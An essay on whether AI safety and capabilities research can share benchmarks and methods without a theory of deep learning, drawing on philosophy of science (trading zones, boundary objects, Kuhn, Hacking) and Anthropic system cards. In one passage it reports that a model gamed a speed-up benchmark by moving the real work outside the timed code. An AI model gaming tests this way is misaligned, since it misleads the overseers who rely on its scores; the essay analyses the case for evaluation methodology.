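# Whether AI safety and capabilities research can share methods without sharing a theory of deep learning

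## What is shared and what is disputed

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, in which a computer gradually adjusts the numerical weights of a large neural network until the network does well on a body of examples. People in the field commonly distinguish capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply, from safety research, which aims to prevent or reduce harm from them. The two groups use many of the same tests and tools, and neither has a generally accepted theory of why trained networks learn and behave as they do.

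For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives its new models a program that trains a language model and asks them to make it run faster. The score is the average speed-up. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks, lists scores of 16.53× for Claude Opus 4.5, 34× for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.91× for Mythos Preview.

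An engineer and a safety assessor could both run this test on Mythos Preview and use the result differently. The engineer, who wants to improve the model, compares its score of 51.91 with the previous model's 34 and concludes that it is better at programming. The assessor, who has to judge whether the model is safe to release, compares 51.91 with 4, the threshold that Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of human work. A score below 4 would have helped to rule out that the model can automate AI research, which Anthropic treats as a risk in its own right. All three models score far above 4, so the assessor learns almost nothing from the result, though the engineer can still use it. Anthropic leaves these results out of its ruling and relies mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who talks to staff and watches how the model does in daily research work.

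The engineer and the assessor run the same code and accept the same result, and neither needs to know why neural networks learn. They disagree about what the result can be used for. Fields outside AI have also faced the question of how far groups can share methods before the lack of a theory matters. Scholars of science have described "trading zones" and "boundary objects" that let groups with different beliefs work together.

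### Who does which research

The same company often does both safety and capabilities research, and sometimes the same people do both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two forms, one of which has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Its summary reports the gains in coding and mathematics, then the safeguards a few lines later.

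Writers also disagree about how broadly to define "safety". The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment, includes preventing malicious use. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) argues for a narrower definition, in which safety covers unintended failures and security covers deliberate attacks. The same test of whether a chatbot will help a burglar is safety research under the broad definition and arguably security research under the narrow one.

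It is also unclear what counts as capabilities research. An appendix to *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) contains a questionnaire that asks whether a piece of work advances general capabilities. The capabilities it lists include prediction, efficiency, planning, "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness". Someone worried about systems that ignore their instructions would want to count the last two as safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) tries to get around this problem by asking safety researchers to improve safety by more than they improve general capabilities. It also warns against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing, because greater capabilities can help safety or harm it. *Safetywashing* (2024) takes a more critical view of the overlap, arguing that the blurred line lets developers pass off ordinary progress as safety research.

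Definitions by purpose, like the two at the start, make it possible to ask whether two groups share a method without first deciding which group it belongs to. The overlap remains, because a purpose is hard to check from outside and one project can have two.

### What a theory of deep learning would have to explain

The most ambitious recent case for a theory comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They want a theory that characterises the training process, the representations that form inside a network, its final weights and its performance. It is odd that this should be hard, because nothing about the process is secret. In the simplest case training repeats one update,

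θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the error on the training data and η for the size of the step (the learning rate). Researchers can record every weight at every step. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary by a researcher in the field, calls this the opposite of physics: the fundamental laws are already known, and the trouble is to work out what follows from them when billions of weights interact. Older statistical theory gives firm guarantees for small, simple models. Deep networks learn and generalise better than those guarantees can account for.

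Simon and colleagues rest their optimism on five bodies of work.

Some simplified networks have exact solutions. A network without nonlinear steps only multiplies its input by a chain of matrices, and under suitable starting conditions it provably learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. Real networks are nonlinear but often behave similarly.

Other networks become simpler as their size goes to infinity. In very wide networks, the scaling of the output determines whether training is in a "lazy" regime, where the internal representations hardly change, or a "rich" one, where they adapt to the structure of the data.

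Researchers have also found regularities by measurement. The final error of a language model falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size. In full-batch gradient descent, where every update uses all the data, the sharpest curvature of the error surface typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value.

A fourth body of work concerns hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Its best-known product, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), gives rules for changing settings such as the learning rate as a network gets wider, so that engineers can tune a small model and use the results to set up a large one.

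Networks with different designs, and even different kinds of training data, develop more similar internal representations as they improve. How similar they appear depends on the measure used.

These strands are not equally strong. The power laws are perhaps the most useful, since developers plan large training runs with them, yet no framework can predict their exponents in advance across realistic settings. People trusted these laws and spent money on them before anyone could explain them. Simon and colleagues concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and they credit much of the past decade's progress to organising research around agreed benchmark tasks.

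Simon and colleagues treat rival approaches as allies. The statistical approach tries to explain why a network with far more weights than it seems to need still learns a function that works on new data. The current explanation is that training has a built-in bias towards simple functions, and that the large number of weights makes a good solution easier to find. The information-theoretic approach treats learning as compression, in which a network generalises by keeping what helps prediction and discarding the rest. Simon and colleagues think both pictures are probably right, but that someone still has to show how training produces what they describe. Singular learning theory, which builds on the work of Sumio Watanabe, takes a Bayesian view and describes training as a series of phase transitions governed by the geometry of the error surface. Its application to neural networks grew out of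 interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, and its proponents hope to give that study a rigorous foundation. Others doubt that an older discipline can absorb the subject. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* argues that a purely statistical view misses crucial aspects of the method's success. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the present state as "plural rather than unified by a single theorem", which seems fair.

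### The sceptics

Researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that the systems worth explaining are recent, that many more people now work on them, and that major sciences usually took decades too. Some critics object that solvable models are far too primitive to teach us anything about a large language model, and Simon and colleagues reply that "local theories" of single components are already useful. Other critics want a theory of data instead of a theory of networks, but Simon and colleagues consider both necessary. Still others think a model's high-level behaviour matters most and that a theory of weights cannot explain it. Simon and colleagues accept this limit and propose that their own "learning mechanics" would be the physics of deep learning, interpretability its biology, and the study of behaviour its psychology.

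The reviewer in *Quick paper review*, an assessment posted on a forum for AI safety research, was not persuaded. The reviewer reported pessimism about theory almost everywhere: among people who build AI systems, academics, and all but three or four independent safety groups. The reviewer also found the applications weak, and said that even μP, the best of them, can be derived by experiment or from a simple toy model. A commenter argued that the failure of so much sophisticated mathematics to connect with frontier models is evidence that the answer lies in the data. The reviewer asked why a theory of data should be any more useful, and pointed to simple toy models of how networks store features, which had led to techniques used in production by at least one frontier developer.

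The reviewer's strongest objection is that learning mechanics describes averages over training. It does not try to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and it would not serve as a tool for auditing one. The division into physics, biology and psychology suggests that Simon and colleagues would largely agree. If the reviewer is right, even a completely successful learning mechanics would not tell the assessor what a particular model will do.

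Some critics of current practice never asked for a grand theory. Ali Rahimi, a machine learning researcher, complained publicly about the field's lack of rigour, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rebuked him. Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he did not think the problem was one of theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that researchers could pass on what they had learned without confusion.

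None of these writers claims to have a general theory of deep learning now. They disagree about whether one will come, how much it will cover and whether it will be useful to engineers.

### Three meanings of "theory"

Part of the difficulty is that "theory" can mean a general theory of deep learning, a theory of how a particular research tool works, or a view of which results matter. A group can have any of these without the others.

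Simon and colleagues want a general theory of deep learning. A theory of the instrument is much narrower. It explains why a particular test or tool gives the readings it gives, and when those readings go wrong. Anthropic needed one for the speed-up test. In some runs, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the real work there, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. The clock worked correctly, but its reading no longer showed how fast the real work was done. Anthropic dropped the runs that its checks had flagged, and human reviewers went through every run with a top score. To catch the trick, they had to know what the clock was timing, but not how gradient descent had produced a model that would try it.

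A view of which results matter is closer to a set of priorities than to an explanation. Someone who accepts the ratio proposed in *X-Risk Analysis* will be unimpressed by a method that raises safety and general capabilities by the same amount, while an engineer may be delighted with it. Even with a perfect theory of deep learning, the two could go on disagreeing, because they want different things from the method. The fact that safety and capabilities researchers disagree is therefore weak evidence that the lack of a general theory is to blame, since the cause depends on what they disagree about.

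### Three grades of coordination

The phrase "sharing a method" is just as imprecise. It can mean that two groups use the same procedure, that they also believe each other's results, or that they also draw the same conclusions from those results. The engineer and the assessor use the same procedure and believe each other's results, but they draw different conclusions.

The grades of sharing have different requirements. To use the same procedure, people need instructions and access to the equipment. To accept the results, they need some theory of the instrument, or at least trust in somebody who has one. Drawing the same conclusion takes more, because what follows from a score never depends on the score alone. A higher grade doesn't always require the lower ones, since outsiders routinely accept scores from tests they could not run themselves.

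### From a score to a conclusion

Two philosophers of science have given this last step a compact form. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow from the theory of psychological testing and write

M(F) ∧ A → I.

M(F) stands for the measurements of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the inference. The measurements support the conclusion only when combined with the assumptions. If any part of the argument fails, the conclusion is unsupported, even if the other parts hold.

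Their simplest case is the ordinary machine learning test. A model f makes predictions on a set D of examples that it did not see in training, and the researcher averages the errors:

R̂(f) = (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(f(x), y),

where y is the correct answer for input x and ℓ measures how far the prediction misses it. What the researcher wants to know is R(f), the error to expect on new examples of the same kind. R̂ is a sound estimate of R if the test examples are independent of the model, if they are random draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. The law of large numbers does the rest. Bolder conclusions need more, as the following summary of the five inferences that Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish makes plain.

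| Inference | Claim | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The score holds for new examples of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, random and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | The score holds on other relevant tests | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | The score holds for the task that the test stands for | The test problem describes the task, the data represent it and the metric reflects success at it |
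| Predictability | The best score marks the limit of what any model could achieve | The models are diverse enough, the data sufficient and the relevant features measured |
| Decision | The score justifies a course of action | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

The assumptions for generalisation include nothing about how the model learned, or even that it is a neural network. Two people with opposite views about deep learning can therefore both accept the result, which is a large part of why benchmarks are so easily shared. The assumptions for a decision, however, include costs and benefits, so they openly involve a view of which results matter. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore distinguish interpreting a score from acting on it, since a valid interpretation does not by itself justify the action.

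A researcher needs something closer to a theory of the model to credit it with a hidden trait such as legal reasoning or a sense of morality. That inference, they argue, requires a theory of the trait itself, and how a language model's "cognition" works remains elusive. Many of the claims that safety researchers care about, such as that a model is disposed to deceive, seem to be about hidden traits. The missing theory is therefore likely to hinder assessors more than engineers, who often need to know only that a model's performance generalises.

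### One score, two conclusions

The system card for Mythos Preview contains a case that depends entirely on A. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index, a version of the research group Epoch AI's index, using a statistical method that places models and tests on a common scale. Anthropic then fits two straight lines to its best models' scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio is between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break between the lines. A ratio above 1 means progress sped up, but the error bars are wide and the estimate depends on which benchmarks are included.

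*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside essay based on Anthropic's index scores, finds the jump in those scores more worrying than Mythos Preview's much-discussed hacking skills and asks whether a lasting, faster trend has begun. Such a trend would follow if whatever caused the jump kept working. Anthropic grants that it does not know whether the trend will continue. It addresses the narrower question of whether AI assistance has doubled the pace of progress, and concludes that it has not, for four reasons. First, the people behind the identifiable gains said in interviews that earlier models had not helped them significantly. Second, the slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed. Third, several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution proved overstated when examined. Fourth, higher productivity among researchers does not speed up progress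 by the same amount, because ideas also need computing power for tests at scale.

Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic converts this into an overall speed-up of less than 2, and estimates that a full doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40. Suppose, as a simplification that is not Anthropic's own model, that progress grows as a fixed power e of productivity. Then 40^e = 2, so e is about 0.19, and the present uplift of 4 speeds progress up by a factor of about 1.3. A reader who trusts the same survey but thinks computing power is less of a bottleneck might set e at 0.5. For that reader 4^0.5 = 2, so AI assistance has already doubled the pace. The two accept the same measurements but disagree about e, which is a claim about how research works that a complete theory of deep learning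 would not settle.

Anthropic relies most on the assumption that people, not models, made the advances. It says this is also the assumption it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. Some external reviewers received more information, but everyone else has to take the assumption partly on trust.

People can also reach the same conclusion by different routes, since the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka list are sufficient but not always necessary. In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross the threshold for automated AI research either. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this conclusion reasonable because the model was about as capable as one that had not crossed the threshold, provided that its lower price and higher speed made no difference. But he disliked how Anthropic had reached it, complaining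 that the autonomy tests were saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

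## How scientists coordinate without agreeing on theory

Mowshowitz and Anthropic agreed about Claude Opus 5 while disagreeing about the evidence. Scientists often cooperate despite similar disagreements, and philosophers have long argued about how. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s thought scientists with different theories could work together because they could all report observations in one neutral language. In the 1950s and 1960s Thomas Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend and others replied that no such language exists, because theory shapes what scientists observe. They thought a deep change of theory also changes the experiments, and that scientists on opposite sides of it can hardly compare results. If they were right, researchers in a field with no accepted theory would have little hope of sharing methods.

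In *Trading Zone*, a chapter of his 1997 history of particle physics, Peter Galison rejects both pictures. He argues that physics has at least three communities (theorists, experimenters and instrument makers), each with its own journals and conferences, and that their upheavals come at different times. When quantum mechanics overturned physical theory in 1926–27, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Galison compares this to brickwork, in which the joints in one row don't line up with those in the next, so a break in one row meets solid brick in another. But the three communities also use words such as "mass" in different ways, so he still had to explain how they communicate.

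### Trading zones

Galison borrowed from anthropology the idea that two peoples can trade while disagreeing about what the goods are and even about what trading means. Some peasants in Colombia's Cauca Valley would secretly hold a banknote during a child's baptism, believing that the note received the blessing and would later return to its owner with other notes. A landowner who accepted that note for a few eggs thought of money as neutral capital. The sale still went smoothly because buyer and seller agreed on how to exchange things and on what counted as a fair return. Galison calls a setting where groups work out such local rules a trading zone. The simplified language they develop there is a pidgin, and if it grows rich enough for people to grow up speaking it, linguists call it a creole.

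His main example is the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which opened in late 1940. Radar sends out pulses of microwaves and picks up the echoes. Electrical engineers knew how to analyse a radio circuit as a network of simple components, but microwaves are about as long as the components, so an ordinary wire or resistor radiates the energy away. The laboratory sent the waves down hollow metal pipes instead. Physicists could in principle work out the fields inside a pipe from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but every slot or divider in the pipe posed a new and very hard problem.

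The theorist Julian Schwinger and his group borrowed a trick from the engineers. Engineers already treated a loudspeaker, moving parts and all, as if it were a purely electrical circuit that gave the same output for the same input. Schwinger's group worked out "equivalent circuits" of this kind for the pipes. A simple case from modern textbooks shows the idea. A thin metal plate with a slot in it partly blocks a pipe. The field close to the plate is complicated, but further away there is only an incoming wave, a reflected one and a transmitted one, and a single number b determines their proportions. If the plate absorbs no energy, the share of the power that it reflects is

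R = b²/(4 + b²).

When b = 2, the plate reflects half the power. The physicist finds b by solving Maxwell's equations, while the engineer looks it up in a handbook and treats the plate as another circuit component. Galison argues that neither was translating the other's theory, since the calculations were new to the physicists and the components were new to the engineers.

The formula gives the wrong answer if a second plate stands too close to the first, because the complicated fields around the plates overlap and the two separate values of b no longer apply. An engineer could not discover this limit from the formula alone. Somebody who understands the fields has to work out how far apart the plates must be, so the engineers could ignore field theory only within the range that a physicist had checked.

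The trade also changed the physicists. After the war Schwinger worked on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact, where calculations broke down at very high energies. He dealt with those energies as he had dealt with the fields near the plate, by putting the details that no experiment could reach into a few parameters and calculating only what experimenters could measure. Most physicists adopted this approach, known as renormalisation, though Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum theory, resisted it until his death.

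Theorists sometimes prepare a simplified version of their work for outsiders. In the early 1960s, James Bjorken and Sidney Drell's textbook on quantum field theory grew into two volumes. The first, written partly for experimenters, gives rules for calculating, for example, how light bounces off an electron. The second derives those rules for theorists. The symbol ψ stands for the wave function of a single particle in the first volume, but in the second it stands for a field of operators that create and destroy particles at every point in space and time. Readers of the two books disagree about what the world contains, yet they can compare their calculations with the same experiment. The first volume also omits the proof that the calculations always give finite answers, so experimenters who use it take that result on trust.

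Galison doesn't list the conditions under which trade breaks down, but his examples suggest that the groups must agree on when two things count as equivalent, and that each must need the exchange enough to keep it going. At the radar laboratory, the war created that need. New pidgins are also unstable, and Galison speculates that a third group helps because no single party can then absorb the common language into its own. He adds that successful coordination does not guarantee progress towards the truth. Two groups can keep trading in a measurement that is wrong, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether a system is safe.

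### Boundary objects

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, from 1907 to 1939. Unlike the radar engineers and physicists, the people involved in the museum's work often did not share a goal. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, believed that changes in the environment drive natural selection, and he wanted to observe evolution in progress by sampling the same places over many decades. Annie Alexander, the heiress who founded and funded the museum, had little interest in his theory and wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur collectors liked camping, cared about conservation and wanted to take part in real science. Trappers wanted money, and the university wanted funds and prestige.

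Grinnell standardised collectors' methods without trying to standardise their reasons for collecting. Collectors had to record exactly where and when they caught each animal, and in what habitat. They numbered every specimen from an expedition in a single series and packed even the contents of an animal's cheek pouches in labelled envelopes. They also had to write full notes, even on matters of little apparent value, because nobody could foresee what later researchers would need. An amateur could follow these instructions without knowing any evolutionary theory. Star and Griesemer conclude that standardising methods differs from standardising theory, and that focusing on "how" tends to displace disagreements about "why".

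They use the term "boundary objects" for the things that passed between these groups. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs, and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. Its structure is loose when the groups use it together and much tighter when one group uses it for its own work. The museum had four types.

| Type | Difficulty it eases | Example at the museum |
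|---|---|---|
| Repository | Groups work with different units | The indexed collection, from which each group takes what it needs |
| Ideal type | Groups work at different levels of abstraction | The idea of a species, which matches no single specimen exactly |
| Coincident boundaries | Groups have different goals and sort their data differently | The outline of California, which collectors filled with trails and campsites and biologists with ecological "life zones" |
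| Standardised form | Groups work far apart | The form that a collector filled in for each animal |

Star and Griesemer are clearer than Galison about how coordination fails. They write that a protocol that merely imposes one group's view on the others is "sure to fail". Instructions also have to be strict enough to yield usable records without spoiling the collectors' camping trip. Alexander complained that she could hardly persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head and breaking the skull, and that the extra care she demanded in skinning annoyed the trappers. She still kept one on because she hoped he would catch a panther. The museum paid people who did not share the goal of preserving California's wildlife.

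The term "boundary object" became perhaps too popular. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star (2010) complained that many writers had kept only the idea that different groups interpret an object differently. She had also meant the practical arrangements that the groups need for their work, and the movement between the loose common version of the object and each group's stricter one. To call a benchmark score a boundary object by that standard, one would have to show not only that an engineer and an assessor read it differently, but also how each adapts the score to their own work and how the results get back to the other.

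Trading zones and boundary objects may not be rival ideas. In *Boundary objects, trading zones, and stigmergy*, Sims argues that Schwinger's equivalent circuits were boundary objects rather than a pidgin, since both sides worked by manipulating them. He compares boundary objects to the scent that termites leave on a half-built mound, which guides the next termite without a plan. He also thinks people mainly coordinate their actions, whereas Galison speaks of coordinating both action and belief. The collectors in Berkeley fit Sims's description well. But using the same procedure is only the first grade of coordination, and people who accept each other's results also have to adjust some of their beliefs.

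### Shared examples and shared tests

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn explained how scientists can work together without a common interpretation. He argued that they learn their trade more from solved problems than from rules. A student works through the standard exercises on pendulums and inclined planes until a new problem looks like one of the old ones. Researchers can then agree that a piece of work is a model to follow, even if they disagree about what makes it one or have never considered the question.

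Kuhn illustrated the point with a physicist and a chemist who were asked whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it does not produce a molecular spectrum. Each had learned the word from different solved problems, and the disagreement did neither any harm. Kuhn expected such disagreements to stay harmless only while research went well. When familiar solutions stop working, scientists start to argue about rules and standards they had never needed to state.

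In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that scientists coordinate through a shared rule of argument. His "iron rule" requires them to settle their public disputes only by empirical tests, meaning experiments or observations whose possible outcomes the rival hypotheses would explain differently. Philosophy, religion and beauty may guide scientists in private but carry no weight in a scientific journal. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has applied the rule to machine learning benchmarks.

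Strevens does not expect scientists to agree about what a given result shows. Any test relies on background assumptions, such as that the telescope was in focus, and scientists differ over how plausible these are. Because the only permitted reply to an unwelcome result is more evidence, the losing side gathers some. Over decades, this narrows the range of defensible positions. The process needs time and hypotheses that differ in something observable. It cannot settle how much risk a company should accept in releasing a model, since that is partly a question of what people want. A dispute about a model that will be on sale next month may also have to be settled before enough evidence accumulates.

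### Methods that arrive with a theory

In the museum, people took up a method and left the theory to Grinnell. Cancer laboratories in the 1980s instead took up a theory and a set of techniques together, as the sociologist Joan Fujimura describes in her essay *Crafting Science* (1992). The theory was that cancers arise when alterations turn certain normal genes into cancer-causing "oncogenes". The techniques, known as recombinant DNA techniques, let biologists cut out a gene, copy it and put it into another cell. Fujimura called the combination a standardized package.

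The theory and the techniques helped each other spread. The theory gave laboratories a use for their new techniques, and the techniques turned a general idea about cancer into experiments a graduate student could perform. Virologists and geneticists could each pursue their own questions within the theory. Fujimura thought boundary objects were too loose to explain why so many laboratories came to accept the same facts. In a package, the standard techniques restrict what each group can mean by "gene" or "cancer", so the groups' results fit together more closely.

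Fujimura's case suggests that closer coordination carries a risk, because it commits more people to a theory that may be wrong. But the techniques did not require the theory, since many biologists copied genes without believing anything about cancer. Training, funding and a supply of ready-made experiments kept the theory and techniques together. When a method and a theory spread together, it is therefore worth asking whether the method would still work for someone who rejected the theory.

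### The objection that instruments carry theory

A more radical argument, built from the ideas of Kuhn, Feyerabend and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, would make that question pointless.

1. A reading is evidence only in the light of some theory of how the instrument produces it.
2. Anyone who accepts the reading as evidence therefore accepts that theory.
3. The theory of the instrument cannot be separated from the wider theory of the subject, because scientific terms get their meaning from the whole theory in which they occur.
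4. So people who accept an instrument's results must share the wider theory, and people with different theories only appear to share the instrument.

Feyerabend held that when a classical physicist and a follower of Einstein seem to make the same measurement of mass, they are really doing two different experiments. If he was right, safety and capabilities researchers with different ideas about neural networks would not be sharing their tests either.

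The first premise is hard to deny, as the hidden work in Anthropic's speed-up test showed.

The second premise is too strong. Grinnell asked for notes on habitat because he thought that habitats drive evolution, so his theory was built into the collecting procedure, but following the procedure did not make collectors believe the theory. Similarly, readers of Bjorken and Drell's first volume had not proved the theorems in the second. People can rely on an instrument because they trust someone who understands it. The premise is more plausible for a whole community, since trust is little help if nobody in the community can tell when the instrument goes wrong.

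The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Galison tests on Feyerabend's own example. In the early 1900s, several physicists with different theories of the electron disagreed about what mass is. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz both thought the electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Abraham's electron was a rigid sphere, while Lorentz's became flatter as it moved. Henri Poincaré added another kind of force to stop Lorentz's electron from blowing apart. Albert Einstein ignored what electrons were made of and began from measurements with clocks and rulers.

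All these theories implied that an electron gets harder to push sideways as it goes faster, but not by the same amount. If m₀ is the mass at rest and β the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the two main formulas are

Abraham: m = (3m₀/4β²) · [((1 + β²)/2β) · ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − 1]

Lorentz and Einstein: m = m₀/√(1 − β²).

At a tenth of the speed of light, the two masses are 1.004 and 1.005 times m₀, a difference too small for any instrument of the time to measure. At nine tenths, they are 1.82 and 2.29 times m₀.

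Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer therefore measured very fast electrons, sending them through electric and magnetic fields and recording where they landed on a photographic plate. In a simplified version of the experiment, an electron with charge e and speed v crosses fields of strength E and B over a short distance L. The fields push it off course by

d(E) = eEL²/(2mv²) and d(B) = eBL²/(2mv).

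Dividing the second by the first gives Bv/E, so the experimenter can work out v from the two deflections. Either equation then gives the ratio of m to e. This reasoning assumes a law for the force on a moving charge and that the charge stays the same at any speed. The rival theorists all accepted those assumptions, which do not settle where mass comes from. The experiment therefore depended on theory that was not in dispute.

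The theorists behaved as though there was only one experiment. When Kaufmann's results went against Lorentz's hypothesis, Lorentz wrote that he would have to abandon it. Poincaré admitted that the whole theory might be in danger. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly. He analysed the data in detail and designed his own version, but he never claimed that Kaufmann had measured something else. Galison finds no sign in the participants' papers that they were uninterested in interpretation, confused, or able to switch between theories at great speed, as Feyerabend had suggested scientists must be if they see one experiment in such cases. Lorentz's reaction is also evidence against Sims's view, because Lorentz adjusted a belief.

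The physicists agreed on the procedure and on what was at stake, but disagreed about whether to accept the result. Bucherer's later measurements, in 1908, favoured the formula of Lorentz and Einstein. The measurements could not show which of them was right, because both men predicted the same mass while holding very different views of what it was.

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people need theory to build a microscope but can learn to use one by practice, by prodding and injecting what they see. The theory they need to build it is optics, even though they usually use it to look at cells. His best example concerns small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. To check whether the microscope itself produces the dots, biologists can lay the platelets on a tiny labelled grid and find the same square under a fluorescence microscope,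 where they see dots in the same places. The two instruments work by quite different physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same error. The philosopher Peter Kosso later argued that evidence is objective to the extent that the theories behind it are independent of the theory it supports.

The reply fails when the instrument relies on the claim in dispute. If Kaufmann had needed Abraham's formula to work out the electrons' speed, he could not have used the result to test Abraham. The reply also fails when two instruments share a hidden assumption, because their agreement is then much weaker evidence than Hacking's dots. Hacking added a subtler difficulty in *The Self-Vindication of the Laboratory Sciences* (1992). Over the years scientists adjust their theories, apparatus and data analysis until these fit one another, so a good fit is partly their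 own work.

In deep learning, it is harder to find measuring instruments that are independent of the theory in question. A stopwatch or a set of exam questions depends little on any theory of neural networks. But when researchers use one language model to mark another's answers, the instrument is itself a neural network, and explaining how it works would require part of the general theory that the field lacks. Researchers can still check the model's marks independently by comparing them with those of human experts, but they have to assume that the marks are as good on cases they haven't compared.

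### Trading zones in machine learning

Several writers have applied these ideas to AI. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) look at the transformer, a network design that began in machine translation and spread to images, speech and protein structure. They are sceptical of most claims about the benefits of a single design. They argue that sharing a design does not show that networks work like brains, and that it explains little while nobody can explain why the design succeeds. They do grant one benefit, which is that researchers in vision and language can now read each other's papers and borrow each other's techniques. The transformer can therefore act as a trading zone or boundary object without general agreement.

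The traders in this case come from different branches of machine learning, but the same reasoning and warnings ought to apply to safety and capabilities researchers who study the same transformers. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that scientists gain confidence when different methods lead to the same answer, as Hacking argued, and lose this check if one method replaces the rest. A safety researcher who wants to catch errors in a developer's tests therefore has a reason to keep some tools that the developer doesn't use.

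They also worry that the field has become locked in. Researchers have spent years developing software and practical skills for neural networks, so any alternative starts at a disadvantage, whatever its merits. In metric learning, which trains systems to judge how similar two things are, more than a decade of apparent progress nearly vanished once researchers accounted for increases in computing power. Part of the transformer's lead in vision came from engineering improvements that also worked in older designs, which became competitive again once researchers added them. The result looks like one of Fujimura's packages without the theory. Researchers are committed to a set of methods because of the tools and skills that come with them, even though they have no theory showing that these are the right methods.

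Some AI safety researchers have proposed using the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, as a boundary object. They hope it will connect three groups. Applied researchers could build safety cases from tests and experiments, and policymakers could require them by law. Basic researchers could use them as a practical goal that helps them choose their questions, much as public health problems guided Louis Pasteur's work on microbes. The idea's proponents also accept that some groups are not ready for this kind of exchange. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks can already show applied colleagues why their results matter, but those who study idealised agents mathematically will need someone to translate their work.

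Using safety cases this way is an attractive idea, but the people who propose it concede that nobody can yet make a sound one for a very advanced and dangerous system, because the basic science is missing. Grinnell's collectors had skins and notebooks to hand over. A safety case that does not exist can give people a common aim, which may be useful, but they can't exchange versions of it to find out where they differ. A safety case also demands more agreement than a specimen does. A developer and a regulator eventually have to reach one decision about whether to release the model, whereas a collector and a biologist could hold different ideas about the same squirrel.

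*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, claims that AI safety is already a trading zone between universities, AI firms, non-profits and governments. It draws on a sample of technical safety experiments, a map of who publishes with whom, and advertisements for safety jobs. The experiments make speculative dangers tangible, for example by provoking a small instance of the feared behaviour in the laboratory. The map shows people with mixed credentials who connect universities with companies. The paper treats the field's ambiguities as productive.

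These trades between kinds of institution are not the same as trade between safety and capabilities research, since a single company may do both. The people with mixed credentials also complicate the comparison with radar. In Galison's account, physicists and engineers needed a pidgin because they kept their separate identities. A researcher who both improves a model and tests its safety needs no pidgin to share a method between the two tasks. That makes sharing easier, but it also removes one of the conditions for an independent check, because the same person's mistaken assumptions can affect both tasks.

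## Thermometers before an accepted theory of heat

Eighteenth-century investigators of heat had no trusted thermometer against which to check a new one. If they marked a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, the two disagreed in between. When the mercury stood at 50, the alcohol stood at 44, and a tube of water stood at only 26. Nobody knew which liquid, if any, expanded evenly with temperature. Many investigators thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, while others thought it was a motion of the small parts of bodies.

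In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they came to trust a thermometer anyway. A set of lecture notes on his book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lays out the difficulty in steps. An investigator wants to know a quantity X, here temperature, and has to infer it from something observable, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. That requires a law

X = f(Y).

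To find f by experiment, the investigator would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but getting values of X requires f.

### Making the fixed points fixed

Even the fixed points at 0 and 100 were hard to establish. In 1776 the Royal Society in London appointed a committee on thermometers, because the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in their readings for boiling water. People already knew that the boiling point depends on air pressure. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) explains that it also seemed to depend on how the water boiled. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. His thermometer then showed the water reaching 112.2°C before it boiled explosively, which revealed a fault in the standard used to define the thermometer's own scale.

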